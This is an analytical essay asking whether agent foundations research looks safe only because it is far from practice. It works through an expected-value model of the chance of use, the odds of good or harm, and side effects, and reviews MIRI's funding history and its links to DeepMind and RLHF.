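# Does theoretical AI safety research look safe only because it has little impact?

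## Why does theoretical AI safety research look low-risk?

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of them train existing systems, test them, or study how they work internally. A smaller group uses mathematics and philosophy to study agents in general, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. This research, called agent foundations, covers how an ideal agent reasons, makes decisions and trusts its successors.

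The name "agent foundations" comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's web page for the agenda, the researchers deliberately worked on basic, abstract concepts that engineers might need later, because nobody knew much about the design of smarter-than-human systems.

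Theoretical safety research includes more than agent foundations. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security puts decision theory under the same heading as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Agent foundations is the part least connected to any existing system, and it has the strongest reputation for being harmless.

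### What the field studies

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is about agents that are part of the world they act on, and it uses two characters to explain the central difficulty. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't carry a complete model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she has to reason about herself and may end up rebuilding herself. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but any AI system running on a physical computer is in Emmy's position.

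The best-known theory of an idealised agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a recent example of the field's work, examines what happens if AIXI predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails.

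Several narrower problems follow from Emmy's situation. One, in decision theory, is how an agent should choose when it is part of the world and the world may contain copies of it. Another is logical uncertainty, which is about reasoning with limited time to think. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who may be unsure of the facts but immediately knows everything that follows from them, whereas a real machine can have the exact definition of a number without knowing its billionth digit. A third problem is that an agent that builds a smarter agent, or turns itself into one, has to decide whether to trust the result without being able to follow all its reasoning. This trust is hard to formalize because a logical system that simply assumes its own proofs are sound becomes inconsistent.

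The five-and-ten problem illustrates this kind of research. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. But suppose it knows its own source code and can work out what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the five, the usual formula for the expected value of taking the ten divides by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero.

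Demski and Garrabrant then describe an agent that reasons by proof instead. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks foolproof. Now let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", and suppose P had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the five. That would make P true: the first half because the five does pay $5, the second half because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, anything that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P:

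□(□P → P) → □P

(The box means "it is provable that".) So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five dollars. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the long search causes the mistake.

Theoretical AI safety research can look low-risk because it can be done without neural networks or training data, and it offers nothing an engineer could use to improve a chatbot in the short term. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair (2025) describes his work in the field as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He doesn't run experiments on current models because he thinks they don't yet display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

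### The more practical programmes

People usually call agent foundations safe by comparison with three kinds of hands-on work.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second one scores highly. Ngo (2024) observes in *Defining alignment research* that RLHF makes models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently.

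Evaluations test what a system can do or how it tends to behave, and developers use them when deciding what to release. It is not always clear what they measure. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that ask a bare language model about its values or what it would do in an imagined scenario, since the answers may poorly predict how AI agents behave in the real world. OpenAI (2026) also questions on its alignment blog whether such tests capture one coherent trait or mostly a model's reactions to particular situations.

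Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network represent and how they combine to produce an answer. One hope is to spot a dangerous disposition before it shows up in behaviour. Ngo notes that the same techniques can elicit more capable behaviour from a model, for instance by altering its internal activations as it runs.

### Sign, magnitude and the baseline

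Whether research is good or bad on net depends on what it is compared with. The baseline here is the same world without that work. (A project can beat this baseline and still waste the time of people who could have done something better, but that is a separate complaint.)

The *sign* of a piece of work is whether its net effect is good or bad relative to the baseline, and its *magnitude* is the size of that effect. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing the sign. Work is *robustly positive* if its net effect is good across the plausible assumptions about how AI develops. A *capabilities externality* is a gain in AI systems' general capabilities that comes as a by-product of safety research, such as RLHF's effect on coherence. *Safety and general capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, advises researchers to watch for these externalities and to speed up safety more than capabilities.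 It adds that this is awkward in practice because a more capable language model is often better at avoiding harmful answers, so some capability gains are also safety gains.

Even people who agree on the technical facts remain unsure whether safety research does more good than harm. Ngo argues that the harder someone thinks it is to align AI with human intentions, the more likely they are to see most existing research as useless or actively harmful. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* adds that most of the ways research might help haven't happened yet, so people can argue for either verdict and will want to reach the one that favours their own work. Theorists presumably have this bias too.

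### The argument from distance

Spelled out, the case for agent foundations as a safe bet goes like this:

1. Safety research does harm mainly by making AI systems more capable sooner, or by giving people false assurance about systems that aren't safe.
2. To do either, it has to bear on systems that people are building or deploying.
3. Agent foundations is far from those systems.
4. So it is unlikely to speed them up or to lend them false assurance.
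5. It has some chance of making advanced AI safer.
6. So its expected effect is positive.

People usually state only parts of this argument. In the discussion under his post, Ngo says that someone who really hated the idea of making AIs more capable might move from scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) to agent foundations, since scalable oversight will probably do more for capabilities. This supports the capabilities half of step 4, but only as a comparison between the two fields. Ngo also gives a table of research types in which agent foundations is in the corner furthest from simply scaling models up. Mechanistic interpretability is one step from agent foundations, and RLHF is one step from scaling. The table sorts research by how far it looks at worst cases and at a system's inner workings, not by safety, because Ngo thinks the effects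 of research are too hard to predict.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) supports the false-assurance half. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looked unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the obscure problems. Work on the obscure problems doesn't have this drawback. Dai is writing about obscure problems in general, but those involving Löb's theorem seem to be among the least legible to policymakers.

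Soares and Fallenstein made a different argument in MIRI's founding agenda. They chose topics that they thought would help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. They conceded that progress could make intelligent systems easier to design too, but expected it to make aligned ones drastically easier. Their argument depends on a prediction about what effects the theory would have when people used it. The argument from distance needs no such prediction, which is much of its appeal. But the argument from distance fits badly with MIRI's later conduct. According to Ngo, the institute kept some of this research secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities, so it did not assume the work would go unused.

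### The objection

The objection accepts that the theory is far from practice and asks what else follows.

1. Agent foundations can make AI safer only by changing how people build or govern it.
2. Distance from practice makes any such change less likely, whether it would help or harm.
3. So the distance that makes harm unlikely makes benefit unlikely as well.
4. So harmlessness that comes from distance is no reason to think that the theory would do good if people used it, or that its expected value is high.

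This version of the objection is a reconstruction, mostly from scattered remarks. Dai comes closest to stating it. He ranks making obscure problems understandable above trying to solve them directly, because he thinks a solution is unlikely to get into deployed AI while the problem remains obscure. So in his essay, the same obscurity that protects the work from backfiring also keeps it from being used. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, concedes in *How theory can help AI safety* that it is "very difficult indeed" to see how papers on category theory would change what programmers at OpenAI type. In an irritated comment under Altair's essay, someone outside the field asks why anyone should expect the theory to apply to the first really powerful systems if it doesn't explain anything about current AI or human beings. Ngo agreed with another commenter that a research direction's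 place in his table should also depend on how feasible it is.

Step 2 is the most open to challenge because it assumes that distance from application prevents good and bad uses equally, which need not be true. One reviewer of Ngo's post compares the situation to assembling a dangerous machine, where it makes sense to fit the dangerous parts last. On this view, researchers should start with the aspects of agency that don't immediately let anyone build an agent, and the theory would remain distant from application only until someone needed it. The same reviewer worries, though, that time is now too short for this, and that the theory may have to become applicable quite soon.

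Another reply, from Dovetail, is that theory can guide engineers without giving them anything to build, as chaos theory gave forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. A theorem showing that some class of AI design goes wrong would be useful mainly to people deciding not to build it. If agent foundations produced mostly theorems like that, the filter would let through more good than harm. This is a decent reply, but it relies on what the results would do once somebody acted on them, rather than on distance. Soares and Fallenstein started from the same consideration.

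### Three meanings of "safe bet"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "safe bet", which can stand for three different claims.

Calling theoretical AI safety research "low-risk" can mean that it is unlikely to do harm. Its distance from practical use is good evidence of this, at least for the results themselves. But this is a low standard, because a proof that nobody reads also meets it.

Calling theoretical research low-risk can mean that it is more likely to help than to harm if it matters. This claim assumes that engineers or regulators have picked the theory up, so the likelihood of their doing so is irrelevant. Assessing the claim would require an account of what people could build with a finished theory of decision or of trust between agents, and of who would get to it first. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the question of who gets the research matters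 for all safety work, because even a technical advance in alignment can do harm, depending on who receives it and what they do with it.

Or it can mean that the work has high expected value. This requires the probability-weighted good to far outweigh the probability-weighted harm, which a low probability of harm doesn't establish when the probability of good is low too. A programme with a real chance of backfiring can have a higher expected value than a harmless one. Soares and Fallenstein considered the possibility that their work would turn out to be irrelevant. They called this a hazard of any work done in advance, and thought it wiser to start early than to look for all the theory at the last minute. Defenders of the field sometimes add that with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome is very valuable. That may well be true if the theory would improve the outcome,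 but high stakes multiply the harm as well as the good.

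## What does a small chance of use do to the odds of good and harm?

A simple model can separate the three meanings of "safe bet". Let p be the chance of use, the probability that the research changes how people build or govern AI systems. Let q be the probability that the effect is good if they use it. Good use is worth +m, bad use −m, and unused research 0.

The research then does good with probability pq, does harm with probability p(1 − q), and does nothing with probability 1 − p. Weighting each value by its probability gives the expected value:

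pqm − p(1 − q)m = p·m·(2q − 1)

The backfire probability, meaning the overall chance that the work makes things worse, is p(1 − q). For the odds of good to harm, divide one chance by the other:

pq ÷ p(1 − q) = q ÷ (1 − q)

A lower chance of use makes good and harm less likely in the same proportion, so it can't improve the odds of good against harm.

In these terms, "unlikely to do harm" means that p(1 − q) is small, and "more likely to help than to harm if it matters" means that q is above one half. "High expected value" means that p·m·(2q − 1) is large, which is harder to achieve when p is small.

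### Safer and worth less

Suppose that a research programme, if used, has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. If the chance of use is 2%, the backfire probability is 0.8% and the expected value is 0.4 units. If the chance of use is 50%, the backfire probability is 20% and the expected value is 10 units. The first programme looks 25 times safer, but its expected value is also 25 times smaller. Out of a thousand programmes like the first, people would use about 20, with 12 doing good and 8 doing harm. Out of a thousand like the second, they would use about 500, with 300 doing good and 200 doing harm, so the odds of good to harm are three to two in both cases.

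These numbers are illustrative, but people in the field have made similar guesses. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin puts work such as mechanistic interpretability and security at about 60/40 in favour of helping, judged over the next few decades. He adds that almost all of it probably won't matter. This is hands-on work, so a low p isn't unique to theory.

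In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, built a much larger model that randomly selects among the same three outcomes: a project helps, does nothing or backfires. For an imagined project on AI misalignment costing billions of dollars, the default settings were a 97.3% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect would be good. These correspond to p = 0.027 and q = 0.7, with a backfire probability of about 0.8%. The developers told users to take all the defaults lightly.

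Very different programmes can have the same 0.8% probability of backfiring. The programme above has p = 0.02 and q = 0.6. Another, with p = 0.16 and q = 0.95, has an expected value of 14.4, while a third, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, has an expected value of −0.6.

Lowering p lowers the expected value whenever q is above one half, and raises it only when q is below one half, that is, when people would on balance misuse the research. Anyone who counts agent foundations' distance from practice as an advantage in itself is therefore either assuming that the theory would do more harm than good or giving harms more weight than equal benefits. Minimising harm alone is also a strange goal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) points out that the best way to minimise expected harm relative to the status quo is to keep the status quo.

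None of this shows that agent foundations has a low q. If p stays at 0.02 and q is 0.95, the expected value rises to 1.8, the backfire probability falls to 0.1%, and the odds of good to harm are nineteen to one. A defender of the field can accept the whole objection about distance and still believe q is this high, so the dispute has to be about q.

A low p also makes q hard to learn from experience. With p at 0.02, people would use about one programme in fifty, so it would take hundreds of programmes to tell a q of 0.6 from a q of 0.95 with any confidence. Rethink Priorities had a related problem when it simulated projects to prevent human extinction. If the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 simulated runs were too few to show even whether the expected value was positive or negative, and the estimates stabilised only after billions. Nobody has a record that long for AI safety research,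 so estimates of q have to rest mostly on arguments about what people would do with the theory.

### Side effects

Even if nobody uses its results, a research programme has side effects, for example on careers and reputations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, says he has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed somebody important.

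To include this, add a small random term to the model, worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, whether or not anyone uses the research. It averages zero, so the expected value stays the same. When people do use the research, an effect of 1 can't reverse an effect of 100, so the sign depends on how they use it. When they don't, the side effect alone settles the sign, and it is a coin toss. The chance of net harm becomes

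p(1 − q) + (1 − p)/2 = ½ − p(q − ½)

| Chance of use (p) | Chance of good if used (q) | Chance of net harm without side effects | Chance of net harm with side effects | Average size of the harm, when there is one, with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8% | 49.8% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% | 45% | 45 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 49.1% | 1.2 |

The programme that looked 25 times safer now has the less certain sign. Even raising q to 0.95 leaves its chance of doing net good close to 50%, because the quality of the theory makes no difference in the 98% of cases where nobody uses it. Low direct impact can make the sign less certain because there is little direct impact to outweigh the accidents.

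Any side effect, however small, counts as good or harm in these percentages. They would be the same if the side effects were worth a thousandth of a point instead of 1, so a 49.8% chance of net harm could consist almost entirely of trivial annoyances. Such odds needn't decide anything, because the size of the possible outcomes matters as well as their probability. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it can be rational to give up a sure thing for a slight chance of something vastly better, even though the outcome will almost certainly be worse.

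The size of the side effects does matter, though, especially for research that is unlikely to be used. At p = 0.02 and q = 0.6, bad use adds 0.8 points to the expected harm (a 0.8% chance of losing 100). Side effects add as much once they reach about 1.6 points. At p = 0.5, they would have to reach 80 to match the harm from bad use. A theorist with a tiny chance of influencing how people build AI should therefore worry about side effects that an engineer working on a widely used method could reasonably ignore.

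Wiblin and Karnofsky disagree less about the odds than their figures suggest. Wiblin's 60/40 is for work that turns out to matter, while Karnofsky thinks a project's overall chance of being good on net is worse than 51/49 and closer to "50+ε%", or just above half. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.02, the model gives a 50.2% chance of net good over all cases, very close to Karnofsky's figure. They still disagree somewhat, because Karnofsky also doubts that q is that high. He says an alignment method might displace another that would have worked, or help the wrong people keep control of powerful AI. He also wants to count effects over billions of years, and allows that 60/40 is more reasonable for people with smaller ambitions.

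### Are side effects really a coin toss?

The assumption that side effects are equally likely to be good or bad has a counterpart in moral philosophy. *Massive consequences*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, puts forward the underlying hypothesis that the unintended effects of any choice are so much larger than the intended ones that the choice is almost as likely to turn out badly as to turn out well. The choice's expected value would be unchanged.

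Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), examines the idea with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. Greaves argues that such effects don't die away over time, and that they don't cancel out either, because the sum of many independent random steps tends to get further from zero, growing with the square root of their number. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the lady has better consequences than walking past. However, for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and one should help her.

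Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons to expect good indirect effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves children and so affects population size, for better or worse. She denies that inconclusive arguments on both sides oblige anyone to settle on 50/50. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

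If the distinction holds, a research field's side effects are probably a complex case. A course in decision theory might lead a gifted student into AI safety, or it might lead her to a company racing to build more capable systems. These two possibilities aren't symmetric, and someone could find out which happens more often.

The coin toss is therefore a convenient assumption, and the expected value of low-use research is sensitive to it. Suppose the side effects are still worth 1 point but are bad 70% of the time. They then average −0.4, which cancels the expected value of the programme with p = 0.02 and q = 0.6. The programme with p = 0.5 drops only from 10 to 9.6. If the side effects were good 70% of the time, they would double the first programme's expected value.

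The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests estimating such a bias by treating the considerations discovered so far as a random sample of those still to come. Its example is a boy who keeps changing his mind about giving blood. After his first impression, he comes across five further considerations, worth 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. They average 1, but with a standard error of 2.6, so they are almost no help in predicting the next one. Five known side effects of a research programme would be about as little help, unless nearly all were good or nearly all were bad.

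### Many projects together

Wiblin objects that a 51% chance of helping is too harsh an estimate for doubling the number of people working on every approach to AI safety. Karnofsky agrees, because noise falls as the sample grows. A commenter on *Massive consequences* likewise says that "almost as likely" is very different from "just as likely", since a small edge adds up over many decisions.

In the model, a project with p = 0.02, q = 0.6 and side effects of 1 point has only a 50.2% chance of doing net good, but the total from a thousand independent projects like it is positive about four times in five. Projects in agent foundations are not very independent, though. They share assumptions about what an ideal agent is, and if engineers have no use for one of the field's theories, they may well have no use for the others. The chance that a thousand such projects do net good in total is therefore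 closer to the chance for a single project.

### Where the model is too simple

In the model, good use does as much good as bad use does harm. If good use instead has benefit g and bad use has harm h, the expected value is p(qg − (1 − q)h). At q = 0.6, it falls to zero when the harm is 1.5 times the benefit, and at q = 0.95, when the harm is 19 times the benefit. Rethink Priorities' default for the AI misalignment project set the harm from a backfire at 30% of the benefit from a success. Unequal benefits and harms change how high q must be for the expected value to be positive, but p still doesn't affect its sign.

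The calculation also covers only one period, so it leaves out the chance to learn and stop. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues for continuing safety research even when its value is uncertain, because stopping a programme is much easier than starting one. If researchers could foresee and prevent half of the bad uses, the expected value at p = 0.02 and q = 0.6 would double to 0.8. A commenter replies that stopping is often harder than starting once people earn their living from the work and outsiders can't easily judge it. That worry seems fair for agent foundations, which is hard for outsiders to assess. The chance of use, p, also grows over time because a published theorem stays available. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 26% over thirty years.

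Finally, the comparisons above vary p while holding q fixed, as if the two were independent. Rethink Priorities lists the same assumption among the limitations of its own model and warns that correlations it leaves out could reverse the results. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, p is 0.03 and q is 0.9; in the other, p is 0.01 and q is 0.3. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.6, which would suggest an expected value of 0.4, but the true figure is 1.0, because people are more likely to use the theory in the future where it is more likely to do good. Swapping the two values of q leaves the averages unchanged but lowers the expected value to −0.2, because people are then more likely to use the theory where it is more likely to do harm.

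## Has agent foundations work affected how AI is built?

Past use is part of the evidence about p, the chance of use. Agent foundations has had its name since 2014, and people worked on its problems for years before that, so it should be possible by now to see whether anyone has built an AI system differently because of it. Nobody seems to have documented a developer of a leading system applying one of the field's theorems. But the field's researchers also ran conferences, trained colleagues, coined terms and wrote a lot of prose, and some of that work reached AI companies.

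### The 2016 review

The most thorough outside assessment of the theory was done to help Open Philanthropy decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", so it presented that one in person. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda mattered for safety. At the end, the advisors and grant-makers met for a day to compare impressions.

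The reviewers found most of the MIRI work they reviewed nontrivial but unimpressive. They said an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on getting a proof-checking system to reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, their lukewarm reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

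The advisors' view of the work's relevance bears more directly on p. They generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within 20 years through deep learning. In 2016 that was one scenario among several. It now looks likely, because every leading system relies on deep learning and about ten of the 20 years are left.

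Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict, since Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. Much of the remaining case for the grant had little to do with theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about the difficulty of giving machines the right values, and it had drawn other useful people into the field.

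Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI communicated idiosyncratically and undiplomatically. It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the whole problem, or avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. The review therefore describes both good and bad side effects, each apparently important to the grantmakers, but does not estimate their net effect.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. It treats each probability as a price in a betting market and keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader with a reasonably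 fast strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk. It can give sensible odds on a remote digit of a number long before it could calculate the digit.

The advisors remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy thought there was now a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. This argument relies on a small probability of a large benefit. Open Philanthropy did not list harmlessness among its reasons for either grant.

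### Dewey's 10%

In July 2017, a few months before the larger grant, Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, quantified his doubts about the core of agent foundations, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This work aimed to describe, completely and in a principled way, how an AI system should reason and decide, leaving aside whether any computer could run such a system fast enough.

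Dewey gave such descriptions roughly a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research, and considered the lower figure the relevant one for decisions.

He looked for cases in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid a problem in a real one, and found none. His main example was AIXI, which is about as close to a finished theory as the field has. Someone could in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network might fail. Any version of AIXI that needed little enough computation to run might also lose the properties that made the theory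 attractive.

He was also struck by how few AI researchers championed the work. He thought its style might have put them off, because he believed something similar had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he rated as good philosophy that most philosophers had overlooked. But the reviewers in 2016 had described the papers accurately and sometimes admired them, which suggests that the style hadn't kept them from understanding the work.

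The drop from 20% to 10% came from a rival approach, based largely on Christiano's writing. It trains a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than MIRI's. Christiano had argued that such a system wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human wishes. Even a vague grasp would include the fact that people don't want to be killed, and a system that starts out roughly right would ask questions and accept correction. Companies now train language models on human writing and feedback, which is much closer to Christiano's approach than to a set of axioms, though this doesn't show that the resulting models are safe.

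Dewey's 10% assumes that the theory has already matured and covers only the chance that it then helps, so it is not an estimate of p. If the theory had a one-in-five chance of maturing, the chance of it helping would be 2%. Dewey gave no figure for the chance that a mature theory does harm, so his numbers don't give q either. He still thought funders should keep enough of the work going for people to find out if he was wrong, and that MIRI was already about the right size for that. He respected MIRI's researchers enough to think that a credence as low as 1% in their view would be a mistake, and he expected few others to pay for the work.

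Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using, and so added little for people who knew them. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian probability helps researchers see why a method works, even though it isn't a blueprint for any AI system, and Soares hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help in the same way.

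Soares also worried about small mistakes made early. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. This is a good example of an early choice that was hard to undo, but it is less clear that an abstract theory would have caught the problem.

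Another commenter gave a more modest example of what success could look like. When several processes in a program use the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a process that asks for this file will eventually get it", to work out what they want the program to do before they write the code. The logic is useful even though it leaves out most of the program. If a theory of agents could help in this way with one part of an AI system, then Dewey set too high a standard by looking for complete descriptions.

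One reader also criticised the comparison with Christiano's approach, estimating that this approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's and so might look better only because fewer people had found its flaws. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to turn into code, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems. The same reader later noted that all four of the 2016 advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. That is a fair concern about the review, although Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and moved away from it.

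### MIRI parts with its team

By 2024 MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic than Dewey. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute's new priority as persuading policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development. It also announced that MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

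Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this type of work would yield significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus or letting it continue as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. It called some of the team's work "stellar". By this account, the problem was that the research would come too late, which in the simple model lowers p and leaves q unchanged.

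A MIRI employee said nearly the same thing in the discussion below the announcement, writing that the leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, but that its existence was net-positive. Another participant found the decision odd, arguing that if MIRI wanted the world to pause AI development, somebody should be using the extra time to solve the problems that made a pause necessary. The objection has some force, since a long pause is one of the few things that would give slow theoretical work a much better chance of being used.

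In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. One supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the split from MIRI, but then decided that the team would be healthier away from an organisation that had lost hope in its work, and spent weeks helping to arrange a new legal home for it.

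A few individuals and small groups, such as Dovetail, still work on agent foundations. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, had been hosting research on infra-Bayesianism, the study of how an agent can learn and plan when the real world may not match any of its hypotheses. In mid-2024 it was splitting this work off and hoped for money from ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and projected about $8 million for 2026. It puts most of its effort into publicity and policy, but still does a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

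Some insiders never expected practical results. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a LessWrong essay about the history of AI alignment, an early contributor says that agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI systems that companies are developing now. This contributor, who found the main result behind a well-known paper on programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will, calls the field "extremely fun" and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

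### AIXI's students

The evidence that AIXI influenced industry is stronger, though the influence was mainly through people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Hutter later joined the company too. In 2011 Hutter and several colleagues published a simplified version of AIXI that a computer could run. It learned to play a few simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. One of those colleagues, David Silver, later led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo.

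Today's AI systems owe far more to neural networks, large datasets and fast chips than to AIXI. But two very accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He considered this much weaker than the kind of usefulness MIRI was hoping for, and he seems right. Inspiration is also nearly impossible to measure, because the people who report it can't know what they would have thought of without it.

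Researchers' careers are easier to trace. Six people wrote the 2017 paper that applied RLHF to deep learning, and three of them had spent years thinking about ideal agents and their rewards. Legg and Jan Leike had done their doctorates with Hutter, and Christiano had co-written papers with MIRI's researchers. The method uses nothing from AIXI or Löb's theorem, but their earlier work probably had some influence on what they chose to work on next.

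If that counts as an effect of the theory, it could be a large one, since RLHF became a standard part of training chatbots. Whether the effect was good or bad is then as disputed as whether RLHF was. The theory probably deserves only a modest share of the credit or blame, because talented people interested in AI had plenty of other routes into machine learning.

Legg was also worried about the dangers. TIME quotes him as saying that he often raised the subject of AGI (AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can) and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". In 2011 he gave an interview to LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. So at least one founder of a leading company knew this circle and shared some of its worries, but still helped build the company.

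### Introductions and investors

The biggest effect that anyone attributes to MIRI is introducing Legg and Demis Hassabis to their first major funder. MIRI co-founded and organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the introduction happened at a conference MIRI organised, and they count it among several effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

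The funder was the investor Peter Thiel. According to Business Insider's summary of a *New York Times* report, Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

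The introduction may have brought DeepMind forward by months or years, or hardly at all. Hassabis had planned his approach for a year, so he would probably have looked for another way to reach Thiel, but few investors in 2010 would have put money into a start-up that aimed at human-level AI. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety work, invested through his fund in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

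The connection with OpenAI is looser. Elon Musk attended a conference on AI safety in early 2015 and co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a prominent opponent of his company, so he may have overstated Yudkowsky's role. Still, he was there when the decision was made, and his claim fits what Yudkowsky and Soares concede about DeepMind.

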